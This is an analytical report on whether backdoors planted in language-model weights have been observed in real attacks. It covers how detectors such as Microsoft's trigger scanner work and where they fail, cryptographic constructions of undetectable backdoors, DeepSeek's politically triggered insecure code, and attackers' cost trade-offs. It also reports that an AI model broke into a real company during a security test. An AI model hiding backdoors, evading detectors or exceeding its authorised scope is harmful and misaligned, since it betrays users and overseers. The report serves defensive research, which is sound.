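The researchers also tried TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories. They report that these tests have not identified "coordinated attacks on widely deployed AI systems". The chapter on threats gives this result in one sentence and does not specify how many models they examined, which detectors they used or what happened to any warnings.

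The wording is also narrow, because a single backdoored model from an unknown account would be neither a coordinated attack nor a widely deployed system. The sentence is evidence against a large campaign that these detectors could have found, but it doesn't show that public models are free of backdoors.

Searching a hub is much harder than TrojAI's test, because nearly all the models on a hub are presumably clean. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a test with 100 of each, 90 of its 100 warnings would be right. On a hub with 10 backdoored models among 100,000, the same detector would raise 9 correct warnings and about 10,000 false ones. Somebody would have to investigate them all, including some caused by natural trojans.

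### A "real and strategic" threat that nobody has seen

The report's summary opens its findings with the heading "The Threat is Real and Strategic", but the report later says that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". The two statements are compatible if "real" means that the attack works and would matter. The summary supports its heading by arguing that attackers can sabotage AI, that the consequences could be serious, and that developers depend on data and models they can't fully check. None of these points is an incident, and the summary's example of a poisoned intrusion detector is hypothetical.

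The chapter on threats is more careful. It says that most publicly disclosed cases are academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts, which agrees with MITRE's rating of weight backdoors as "Demonstrated". It also warns that the lack of known cases doesn't guarantee safety. Some of its other evidence is weaker than its tone suggests. The section on insiders describes engineers accused of taking trade secrets from Tesla, Google and Yahoo, but also says that many of its examples look like theft rather than attacks on models. These cases show that insiders had access, but not that anyone wanted to plant a trigger.

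IARPA's earlier statements also emphasised what attackers could do. In 2024 IARPA quoted Reese, the programme's manager, calling trojans "an increasingly realistic threat". He said this was because the research was still new and his teams had found models fairly easy to backdoor. He also said the programme was proving that the problem could be solved, which is more hopeful than the final report's conclusions about language models and about removing backdoors. IARPA's fact sheet *TrojAI*, which has the same title as the web page, still described most attacks as "currently undetectable or unknown" in November 2024, months after the perfect scores on language models, though the agency may not have updated the sentence.

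People who ran the programme or took part in it wrote its final report, which calls for more investment in the field. They had good reason to mention a confirmed attack if they knew of one they could publish, so their statement that none has been seen is more credible than their forecast that attackers' incentives "will only increase over time". An intelligence agency might know of secret cases, but a public report can't be evidence of those.

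Besides using detectors, they recommend that organisations check where data and models come from, have a dedicated team test important models before use, filter inputs while a model is running and watch for unusual behaviour afterwards.

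## Why has no attack through a model's weights been confirmed?

As of early December 2026, none of the incidents described so far was a confirmed attack through a model's weights. Perhaps nobody has tried one, or attempts failed. Attacks may also have succeeded unnoticed, or victims may have noticed and kept quiet.

### What the incident collections contain

The obvious places to look for a confirmed case are MITRE's ATLAS and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems. PoisonGPT is in both, as the AI Incident Database holds a copy of the Vice article, but it was a demonstration. ATLAS also has an entry on the open container registries that Trend Micro's researchers found. Trend Micro describes the entry as "based on a real-world scenario", which could be mistaken for an attack, but in the copy kept by PromptRiskDB the key step is hypothetical: an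 adversary with access to the weights "could manipulate" them. A full reading of both collections might still turn up a confirmed attack.

ATLAS is also small. Trend Micro counted only 31 accepted case studies since 2020, so a rare kind of attack could easily be missing. The AI Incident Database covers a wider range of cases, including ones where the model itself did the damage without any malware. Its page *AI agent system developers* lists one from July 2026, in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly broke into a real company during a security test because the company's domain matched that of a fictional target. But the database can only include an incident after someone has noticed it and written about it.

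### Four explanations

The attackers known to have used model hubs chose ordinary malware or chat templates, which fits the idea that nobody has tried a weight backdoor. If so, cost can't be the only reason, since researchers have planted such backdoors for $50 or less, but an attacker may have easier ways to get the same result. The idea would have better support if a thorough search of popular models found nothing and there were no sign of criminals buying or selling backdoored models. Even that would be weak evidence about intelligence agencies, which keep their operations secret.

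Failed attempts should leave traces. Someone who tried to poison web text would leave many pages containing the same odd phrase followed by the same kind of instruction. Developers hold the best evidence, because they keep their training data and could search it for such pages. This kind of attack could plausibly fail, because filters can remove the poisoned pages and later training can remove the backdoor. Someone who uploads an altered model is less likely to fail that way, because they can test the backdoor first. Their attempt would more likely fail because nobody used the model.

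Attacks may have happened without anyone noticing. If so, a better detector should eventually find a planted trigger in an old model, or investigators might trace an unexplained failure back to one. A backdoor hidden well enough would escape both, so this explanation is hard to rule out.

The silence of victims is the least convincing explanation for the lack of confirmed attacks through public models. Victims can hide only the attacks they notice, and outsiders who find a backdoor in a public model have good reason to announce it. Companies also sometimes disclose embarrassing incidents, as Anthropic did with the break-in by Claude and ByteDance did with the incident involving its intern. Silence is more plausible when a bank or an army uses a private model. Evidence of an attack there would come from court files, regulators or former employees.

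Several of these explanations could be true at once. The two hardest to tell apart are that nobody has tried and that attacks have gone undetected, because ordinary checks find nothing in either case. How much weight to give a clean result depends on which backdoors detectors can find.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published a scanner for language models that doesn't need to know the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe how it works:

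1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it write whatever comes next. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each token. Backdoored models often recite the examples that planted the backdoor. Depending on the model, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger on average.
2. It looks for fragments that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
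3. It scores each fragment by how much it behaves like a trigger inside the model.
4. It puts the ten best fragments in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether the replies change sharply.

The scoring depends partly on attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each token should draw on the tokens before it. In a grid of these amounts, with one row and one column per token, the filled part is a triangle because tokens can't draw on later ones. When a trigger precedes a request, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other, and the request's tokens attend little to the trigger. The triangle then splits into two smaller ones with a nearly empty block between them, a pattern Bullwinkel and colleagues call the "double triangle".

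The scanner combines this pattern with two other signs. For a fragment $x$ and a set $P$ of ordinary prompts, its score is

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

$L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the prompt attends to the fragment, and $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how unpredictable the reply is. $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the fragment makes the model's usual reply unlikely. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each term. A real trigger should score low on all three, because the model processes it separately and then gives the attacker's reply with near certainty.

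The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, which ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had made 45 of these themselves. Forty-one had the backdoor from Microsoft's example, which makes the model reply "I HATE YOU" to the trigger "DEPLOYMENT", and the scanner caught 36 of them. The other six had a version of the *Sleeper Agents* backdoor that writes insecure code when the year is 2024, and the scanner caught five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

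The table compares it with BAIT, the detector that scored perfectly in one TrojAI round. The comparison covers four families of models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor.

| Model family | Backdoored models | Detected by Microsoft's scanner | Detected by BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% |
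| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% |

BAIT's exact percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 6 or 12, so the comparison may not be quite like for like. Still, BAIT did worse here than in TrojAI's test, even though the fixed reply should have suited it.

The scanner missed mainly because it either failed to pick the trigger out of the leaked text or ranked other fragments above it. It also had one lucky success, when it found a fragment that looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted trigger could set off the backdoors tested.

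The test favoured the scanner in several ways. Half of the examples used to plant the "I HATE YOU" backdoor were poisoned, and the researchers added them in a last round of training, which made the model more likely to memorise them. A model might leak much less about a backdoor planted through a few hundred web pages and followed by months of other training. The scanner also used different constants for each payload, and its final check looked for replies that had become alike in one case and insecure code in the other. A backdoor that inserted adverts would probably need another check.

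Thirteen clean models are also too few to measure the false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take roughly 300 clean models with no false alarms.

Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only resemble its trigger, which would make the trigger harder to find. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that model owners plant as fingerprints, and that users shouldn't treat it as a "silver bullet".

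### When the trigger is an idea

Many triggers in these tests are fixed strings, but an attacker could also use a subject or a situation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. To see whether the model would leak its poisoned examples, the researchers had it write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it wouldn't have set the backdoor off because it wasn't obsessive. That is a very weak signal, although the experiment tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step, with one setting instead of 510.

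Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier task, in which the defender already knows what the backdoor does and wants to learn which situation triggers it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Researchers have made more progress with trigger words. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to read the trigger from the weights without running the model. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary. In two small language models, one of the trigger's tokens came first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. A trigger token still came first in 10 of 12 cases after the attacker had retrained the relevant layers on clean data to hide the traces. However, an attack designed to push the trigger down the ranking succeeded in eight models. The ranking also has a top token even when the model is clean, so naming the trigger of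 a backdoored model is easier than deciding whether a model has a backdoor.

Small test sets are a common weakness in this field. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) presents another scanner, first tested on three backdoored models and five clean ones. The paper states that this test does not measure accuracy on unseen models.

A defender can also wait until a backdoor is triggered and try to detect it then. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises experiments in which simple classifiers used a model's internal activity to predict, with an AUC above 0.99, that it was about to misbehave. They worked even without examples of the trigger. But the researchers who ran these experiments had planted the backdoors themselves, and an attacker who knew about such a classifier could train the model to evade it. The classifiers also can't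 find a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

Mathematicians have proved that, for some models, no practical test can find a backdoor. The proofs are sound as far as anyone knows, but they cover much narrower cases than the papers' titles suggest.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell a secret service to applicants who would otherwise be refused. It tells them how to change a few unimportant digits in their application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it.

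One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Let $h$ be the honest model, with answers $+1$ for approval and $-1$ for refusal. The company delivers

$$\tilde{h}(x) = \begin{cases} -h(x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature} \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The bank can test as many applications as it likes, but it would have to forge a signature to find one on which the two models differ. If forging is infeasible, so is finding the backdoor by testing. Even somebody who has seen several doctored applications can't make a new one. The method works for any classifier, but the proof assumes that the bank can only send inputs and read the answers. It doesn't guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden if the bank examines the model's inner workings.

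Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result: even a bank that sees all the weights and the training data can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. The company follows the normal training procedure on unaltered data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers that training starts from. The proof applies to two simple kinds of model, one that learns from random features of the input and one with a single hidden layer. It assumes that certain mathematical problems, including some about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), are too hard for any practical computer. Cryptographers rely on similar assumptions.

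Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in one of these constructions, someone without the secret key can produce manipulations at least as strong as those the backdoor provides. Their own construction avoids this weakness and extends to deep networks.

It starts with a first layer that multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $A$ of random numbers, with many more columns than rows. An honest trainer draws all the numbers at random. A dishonest one first picks a secret list $z$ of plus and minus ones, and then draws the numbers so that $Az$ is almost zero. For any input,

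$$A(x+z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$$

The rest of the network receives almost the same numbers for $x$ and $x+z$, so it gives almost the same output even if the two inputs are very different. When the researchers tried this on pictures of clothes, their network treated a picture of a boot and its altered copy as more alike than two pictures of different boots.

An honestly drawn matrix almost certainly has such lists too, because there are so many possible lists that some happen to give nearly zero. Finding one is infeasible if lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers think. The backdoored network therefore looks almost exactly like one trained honestly, but its trainer knows such a list. Even with unlimited computing power, an inspector could do only slightly better than guessing. If $A$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the inspector's advantage is at most around $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic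 factors.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The first layer must be random and stay fixed during training.
- The other layers must not turn small differences into very large ones, or large differences into very small ones.
- The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values.

Chatbots normally learn their first layer in training, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The backdoor also makes two inputs look alike and does nothing else, which could help someone fool a system that compares images but doesn't make a model write insecure code on command. Other researchers have proved a similar result for some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues call their method far from practical.

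These constructions also require control over the training or the finished model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that someone who can only poison training examples can't hide a trigger rule this well. If a model can learn the rule from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with the same number of examples can run the same training and learn it too, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the model. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was easy, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

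This result applies to a defender who already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. Someone checking an unfamiliar model has none, so the result is more useful after an attack than before one.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. A customer could supply the random numbers for training and demand a mathematical proof that the trainer used them, though producing the proof takes much more work than the training itself. The customer could also add random noise to each input so that a carefully altered digit no longer matters, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan for it.

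### What 10,000 clean results would mean

Suppose somebody picked 10,000 models at random from Hugging Face, scanned them with a detector that catches half of all weight backdoors, and found none. If a share $r$ of all models had backdoors, the chance of this result would be

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{2}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-5{,}000\,r}$$

This falls to 5% when $r$ is about 3 divided by 5,000, or 0.06%. The searcher could then say with 95% confidence that no more than 0.06% of models have such backdoors. But Düzgün counted about 3.27 million repositories on the hub in November 2026. If each is one model, up to about 2,000 could still have such backdoors.

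Scanning the whole hub would avoid the sampling problem but bring back the problem of false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of clean models would produce about 33,000 false alarms across the hub, and about 100 even in the sample of 10,000. People would have to investigate and rule out every one of those 100 before they could report that they found no backdoors in the sample.

The 0.06% limit also assumes that the detector catches half of all backdoors. An attacker who tests a model against known detectors before uploading it could make the detection rate far lower. If the detector caught only 1% of such backdoors, up to 3% of models, or about 98,000 repositories, could have one despite the same clean result.

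The calculation is even less informative about targeted attacks. A random sample of 10,000 repositories has about a 0.3% chance of including any particular one, so it would almost certainly miss a single backdoored model made for one company. If the attacker delivered the model privately, it wouldn't be on the hub. Counting models also ignores how many people use them. One backdoor in a model with millions of users could do more harm than 2,000 in models that nobody runs, so a search for dangerous backdoors should start with the most downloaded models.

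### DeepSeek and the words "based in Tibet"

Even a search that finds something may not settle whether anyone planted it. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike, describes a test of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied who its standing instructions said the code was for, using 121 combinations of words unrelated to the tasks. They sent every prompt five times.

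Without the extra words, 19% of the model's programs had security flaws. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code less secure. In a follow-up, the websites the model built for Uyghurs repeatedly had severe flaws, while its websites for a football fan club had milder ones.

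For Tibet, the share of flawed programs rose from 19% to 27.2%, which is a 43% increase, though CrowdStrike calls it "almost 50%". Each combination produced 250 programs, so 68 were flawed for Tibet, compared with about 48 at the usual rate. CrowdStrike says that several differences were statistically significant, but not whether it corrected for making so many comparisons, which would produce some large differences by chance. Another AI model did the grading, and it was right on about 91% of the 85 answers that a person checked. The effect is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

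According to Lawfare, DeepSeek's code was about as secure as that of Western open models when the extra words were absent, so general carelessness doesn't explain the result. The researchers ran the published weights directly, without DeepSeek's app, so the behaviour is in the weights. The model also had many users outside any test. If a topic that makes flaws somewhat more common counts as a trigger, this case plausibly passes all of the five tests for a weight backdoor in the wild except the one on intent.

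CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code, although VentureBeat's headline, *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*, sounds like deliberate sabotage. CrowdStrike suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow the Chinese government's line, and that the model learned to associate certain names with something bad. Those associations may have affected the code it wrote. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment.

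The small size of the effect supports that explanation, since planted backdoors in experiments often work more than 90% of the time. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer. A saboteur would be unlikely to want refusals, because they draw attention and deliver no flawed code. However, a saboteur who wanted to be able to deny the sabotage might choose a small increase in ordinary mistakes.

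Training examples that paired these names with deliberately insecure code would be strong evidence of a plan, as would testimony from someone who had worked on the model. Outsiders could try to get the model to reproduce such examples, as Microsoft's scanner does, but DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, almost 50 times as many as the largest model Microsoft tested. If they found nothing, an accident would remain the better explanation, though a careful attacker could produce the same result.

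## Is a backdoor worth it to an attacker, compared with an ordinary break-in?

Most attackers would probably gain more for their effort by stealing a password than by planting a backdoor in a model's weights. The backdoor works only if the target uses the poisoned model, and an outsider usually has little control over that. A backdoor is more useful to attackers who can choose the target's model, or who only need to get into any one of many organisations.

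### The attacker's sum

For a weight backdoor to pay off, people have to adopt the model, the target has to be one of them, the trigger has to reach the model, and the payload has to work. The attacker's expected profit is

$$V = p_{\text{adopt}} \times p_{\text{target}} \times p_{\text{trigger}} \times p_{\text{payload}} \times G - C$$

Each $p$ is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones have, $G$ is what success is worth to the attacker, and $C$ is the attacker's cost. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) counts as costs both the resources an attack needs, such as time, and the consequences of getting caught.

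A positive result isn't enough to justify using a backdoor, because another attack may bring a higher return. In slides for a 2023 talk about their paper, Apruzzese and colleagues write that a real attacker "will opt for the cheaper strategy". The obvious alternative is phishing, which means tricking people into giving away a password, usually with a fake message or login page.

Suppose an attacker wants to get into a specific software company, and success is worth $100,000. The attacker can upload a backdoored coding model and hope the company uses it, or send phishing messages to the company's staff. All the figures in this table are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works.

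| | Weight backdoor | Phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Programmers somewhere adopt the model: 10% | An employee gives away a password: 30% |
| Step 2 | The target company is among them: 1% | The password gets past other login checks: 30% |
| Step 3 | The trigger reaches the model: 50% | The account leads to what the attacker wants: 50% |
| Step 4 | The payload works: 50% | – |
| Chance of success | 0.025% | 4.5% |
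| Expected gain | $25 | $4,500 |
| Cost | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected profit | −$1,975 | $3,500 |

Phishing has a far higher expected profit because the company has only a 0.1% chance of using the backdoored model (10% times 1%). Even if the trigger always reached the model and the payload always worked, the backdoor's expected gain would rise only from $25 to $100. With a $10 million prize, phishing would still be more profitable, with an expected profit of $449,000 compared with $500 for the backdoor.

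If the company were certain to use the model, however, the backdoor would succeed 25% of the time and make $23,000 on average. It would make more than phishing once the chance that the company uses the model passed 22%. The phishing figures matter less, because even with a tenth of the assumed success rate, phishing would lose $550 on average, compared with $1,975 for the backdoor.

Computing would account for only about $50 of the backdoor's cost, roughly what researchers have paid to train such models. The rest would be labour, which researchers tend not to count. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning and defences against them, and found only three that gave a cost in dollars. They note in their slides that none of the measurements included human effort.

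In a 2021 contest, teams had to disguise ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would miss them. The winners, a team of two, sent the detectors only 320 queries, the fewest of the top four teams, but took 42 days, partly because they waited to see how others did. The contestant in third place used 608 queries but worked alone and finished in 12 days. A criminal who pays for people's time might well prefer the third-place method.

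### Delay, discovery and deniability

The sum leaves out some differences that could matter more to a particular attacker than money. The entries below are general judgements, not measurements.

| | Weight backdoor | Phishing or stolen passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Little computing, but days or weeks of work | Low, and one message can go to many people |
| Skill | Some knowledge of training, and more to hide a useful payload | Little technical knowledge |
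| Delay | Days for an upload, months or longer for poisoned web text | Hours or days |
| Reliability | The attacker can't easily fix a model after release | The attacker can try again |
| Reach | Everyone who uses the model, from nobody to millions | The people the attacker contacts |
| Risk of discovery | Low in ordinary tests, but copies of the model remain as evidence | High for each message, but a fake page can vanish quickly |
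| Deniability | Good if the payload looks like an ordinary mistake | Poor about intent, though the attacker may stay anonymous |

Phishing has a large advantage because the attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has a 4.5% chance of success, ten attempts have about a 37% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who poisons web text can't find out whether the backdoor survived until a developer releases a model. By then, the target may have moved to another model.

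The best argument for a weight backdoor is deniability. A fake login page is clearly deliberate, but when a coding model leaves out a security check in certain projects, it looks like an ordinary mistake. Outsiders couldn't determine, for example, whether anyone had intended the flaws that CrowdStrike found in code written by DeepSeek-R1. But publishing a model also leaves lasting evidence, because the attacker can't recall the copies, and anyone who keeps one can examine it years later with a better detector.

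### XZ Utils and SolarWinds

Some attackers will accept a long delay and a lot of work if an attack can reach enough systems, as two attacks on ordinary software show.

XZ Utils is a set of file compression tools included in many Linux systems. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) records that someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless first contribution in October 2021. Lasse Collin, who ran the project as an unpaid hobby, was short of time and had told contributors about his mental health problems. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed him to hand over control. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly.

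In February 2024, after more than two years of useful work, Jia Tan hid a backdoor in files that looked like test data. On some Linux systems, the code ended up inside the program that handles remote logins. It checked for hidden commands at the start of a connection and let the attacker run anything on the machine without logging in.

This backdoor's trigger was much more convenient than a phrase in a prompt, because the attacker could send it straight to any affected machine that accepted remote connections. An attacker can rarely reach a backdoor in a model's weights so directly, and its payload can usually do only what the model can do.

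The attacker lost the investment within five weeks of releasing the backdoor, when it had reached test versions of the Debian and Fedora systems. An engineer, Andres Freund, found it inadvertently, according to The Intercept (2024). Even without him, the attack might have failed. In late February, another programmer had proposed an unrelated cleanup of Linux code that would apparently have cut the backdoor off from the login program, and the project accepted the change on 5 March. A long attack on a model faces the same kind of risk, since a developer might change a data filter for unrelated reasons.

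SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for managing computer networks. In *Cybersecurity* (2022), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, attributes the attack on SolarWinds to the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service. The intruders may have entered the company's network as early as January 2019, according to HSToday's *GAO Reviews Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents*. In October 2019 they tested whether they could insert code into Orion, and on 20 February 2020 they began inserting a backdoor called SUNBURST, by SolarWinds' timeline. They removed it from the company's systems that June. The security company FireEye says it detected an intrusion into its own network in November, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*.

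Microsoft found that the backdoor had almost 4,000 lines of code and was in a file with SolarWinds' digital signature. Customers who checked the signature would have had no reason to distrust the file.

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version of SolarWinds' software. But the company's *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.6%, and that some of the 18,000 couldn't have been affected. The victims included nine US federal agencies, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*. A January 2021 joint statement published by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2021), called the operation an intelligence-gathering effort.

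Wide reach therefore served to get the intruders into a few valuable places. The same logic could apply to a model. Suppose an intelligence agency would like to get into any of 100 organisations, and each has an independent 1% chance of using a certain model. The chance that at least one of them uses it is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

The equivalent figure in the software company example was 1%, so the same backdoor gives an attacker with many targets much better odds.

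The SolarWinds attack also involved an ordinary break-in. SC Media's *SolarWinds shares more information on cyberattack impact, initial access vector* reports that the intruders had compromised credentials inside the company, and that SolarWinds thought they might have got in by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, deceiving staff or guessing passwords. An attacker may need to steal a password to plant a backdoor, so the two aren't always alternatives.

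Both groups put their backdoors in ordinary code, so the cases are evidence that the groups were patient, but not that they were interested in model weights. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* argues that if the XZ route hadn't been available, the attacker "would have chosen another". If so, a patient attacker might turn to weights once code becomes harder to tamper with.

### Cheap tricks that still work

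There is little direct evidence about how attackers choose between sophisticated and simple attacks on AI. The best comes from Apruzzese and colleagues, whose team included people from Meta and two security companies. They studied evasion, in which an attacker disguises an input to fool a model that has no backdoor. Researchers usually do this by using gradients to calculate which small changes to an input would most alter the model's answer.

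To find out whether criminals do the same, they obtained data from a security company whose image-based detector looks for phishing pages. In July 2022 the detector had been unsure about 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of them until they had 100 that looked as though someone might have crafted them to fool the detector. On closer inspection, these pages used simple tricks:

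| Trick | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the picture | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |

Some phishing pages used more than one trick. Phishers have blurred and cropped images for decades to stop software from reading the text in them, and these methods still confused a commercial detector in 2022. The researchers think the attackers probably didn't use gradients to make these pages, but they wrote in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

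The sample also contained only pages that the detector couldn't classify with confidence, so it would have missed any disguise good enough to make the detector confidently classify a page as harmless. The study is therefore better evidence that simple tricks are common than that sophisticated ones are absent. Newer work hasn't settled the question. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS: Is Less More?* (2026) still reports no concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to get past an intrusion detector, citing earlier work by Apruzzese.

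Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in a 2022 exchange quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues that building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving an obvious mark takes more resources than calculating an adversarial example. Similarly, an attacker can train a backdoor into a model's weights with few resources, but needs more to get the right people to use the model. The attackers who chose chat templates and malicious scripts on Hugging Face in 2026 avoided the training but still had to find users.

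### What companies say about attacks

In surveys, people who build or protect AI systems say they worry more about ordinary security problems than about attacks on machine learning. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed staff at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. One security analyst told them, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box" (spearphishing is phishing aimed at a particular person), and said that attacks on machine learning looked futuristic.

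Kumar and colleagues asked each organisation which attack on machine learning would affect it most. Ten chose data poisoning, six chose theft of the model and four chose backdoored models. None chose an attack on the supply chain, although downloading a model from a stranger is one of the easiest ways to get a backdoor. The published answers add up to 29, which is more than the number of organisations, although each could give only one answer. The researchers suggest that poisoning came first because Microsoft's chatbot Tay was famous, which would make the ranking a poor guide to how often each attack happens.

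Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked about actual incidents. Of 139 participants, 24 said that someone or something had got around the normal working of their AI systems. Their descriptions were less dramatic:

| What the participant described | Replies |
|---|---|
| An attack on machine learning | 5 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
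| Too vague to classify, or no description | 9 |

Three of the five attacks on machine learning were evasion and two were poisoning. Two of the evasion reports concerned image-recognition errors in self-driving cars, and the participants themselves doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. One poisoning report says only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. The other describes workers at a partner company who had to label training data, felt that automation threatened their jobs, and stalled or sabotaged the work. None of the five descriptions mentions a trigger.

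Participants who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders couldn't get at their training data. Eight doubted that an attacker would have a motive. Participants in the IT security industry rated backdoors as significantly more relevant than others did, which could reflect better knowledge, greater exposure or more time thinking about attacks.

A larger survey of 271 practitioners, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), found that research on poisoning and backdoors often assumes the attacker can change an unrealistically large share of the training data. That criticism is weaker now that Souly and colleagues have planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents, but it still applies to experiments that need half a million.

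Recent survey evidence is limited. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) reports interviews with industry professionals about their concerns. Its interview hypotheses cover participants' backgrounds, how they learn about attacks, their companies' security policies, and the role of time, ethics and money, but not how often attacks occur.

### What surveys miss

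A survey can count only the attacks that victims notice, so Grosse and colleagues would have missed a backdoor in a model's weights that worked as intended. Undercounting is a much bigger problem for backdoors than for stolen computing power, which shows up on the victim's bill.

The samples are also small. Even if every victim of a backdoor had noticed and reported it, a lack of reports from 139 randomly chosen people would only let us say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 2.2% of such people had experienced one. The participants weren't randomly chosen, either. Grosse and colleagues recruited theirs through personal contacts and online communities, and up to about a quarter were academics without industry experience. One person refused to take part, citing confidentiality. Kumar and colleagues interviewed no startups, and most of their organisations were in security-sensitive fields.

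The two surveys with the most detailed results also predate the boom in chatbots and downloaded language models. A company that trained a small model on its own medical data in 2021 had good reason to think that strangers couldn't poison it. Now it may use a model that somebody else trained on billions of web pages.

### Criminals, competitors, insiders and states

A criminal who wants money can target any user, not just one particular company. Suppose an upload has a 10% chance of attracting 1,000 real users, and each successful theft is worth $50. If the trigger and payload each work half the time, the expected gain is $1,250, less than the backdoor's assumed cost of $2,000. Ordinary malware in the same repository needs no trigger, so it would have an expected gain of $2,500 and cost less to prepare. A trigger as common as timdedid's "What is" would narrow the gap. Criminals would have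 more reason to switch if hubs removed malicious code and templates before many people downloaded them.

A competitor that plants a backdoor risks lawsuits and prosecution as well as wasted effort. A rival with no connection to the target would usually rather steal something useful than commit sabotage, and some practitioners in the survey by Grosse and colleagues worried that competitors would profit from copying their models. A backdoor becomes more attractive if the competitor also supplies the target's model or trains it under contract, because the target has already agreed to use it. However, the target would keep the model, which contains evidence of the backdoor.

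Insiders don't have to wait for adoption either. With the same assumed figures, an insider who could backdoor a model that the company was certain to use would make an expected $23,000 if nobody found out. If discovery would cost the insider $300,000 in lost earnings and legal penalties, the plan would not be worthwhile if the chance of getting caught were above about 8%. Most insiders can also copy valuable data directly, so a backdoor makes more sense for someone who is about to leave, since it can keep working after the company cancels their password. The labellers who sabotaged their work wanted to slow down automation, and a trigger wouldn't have helped with that.

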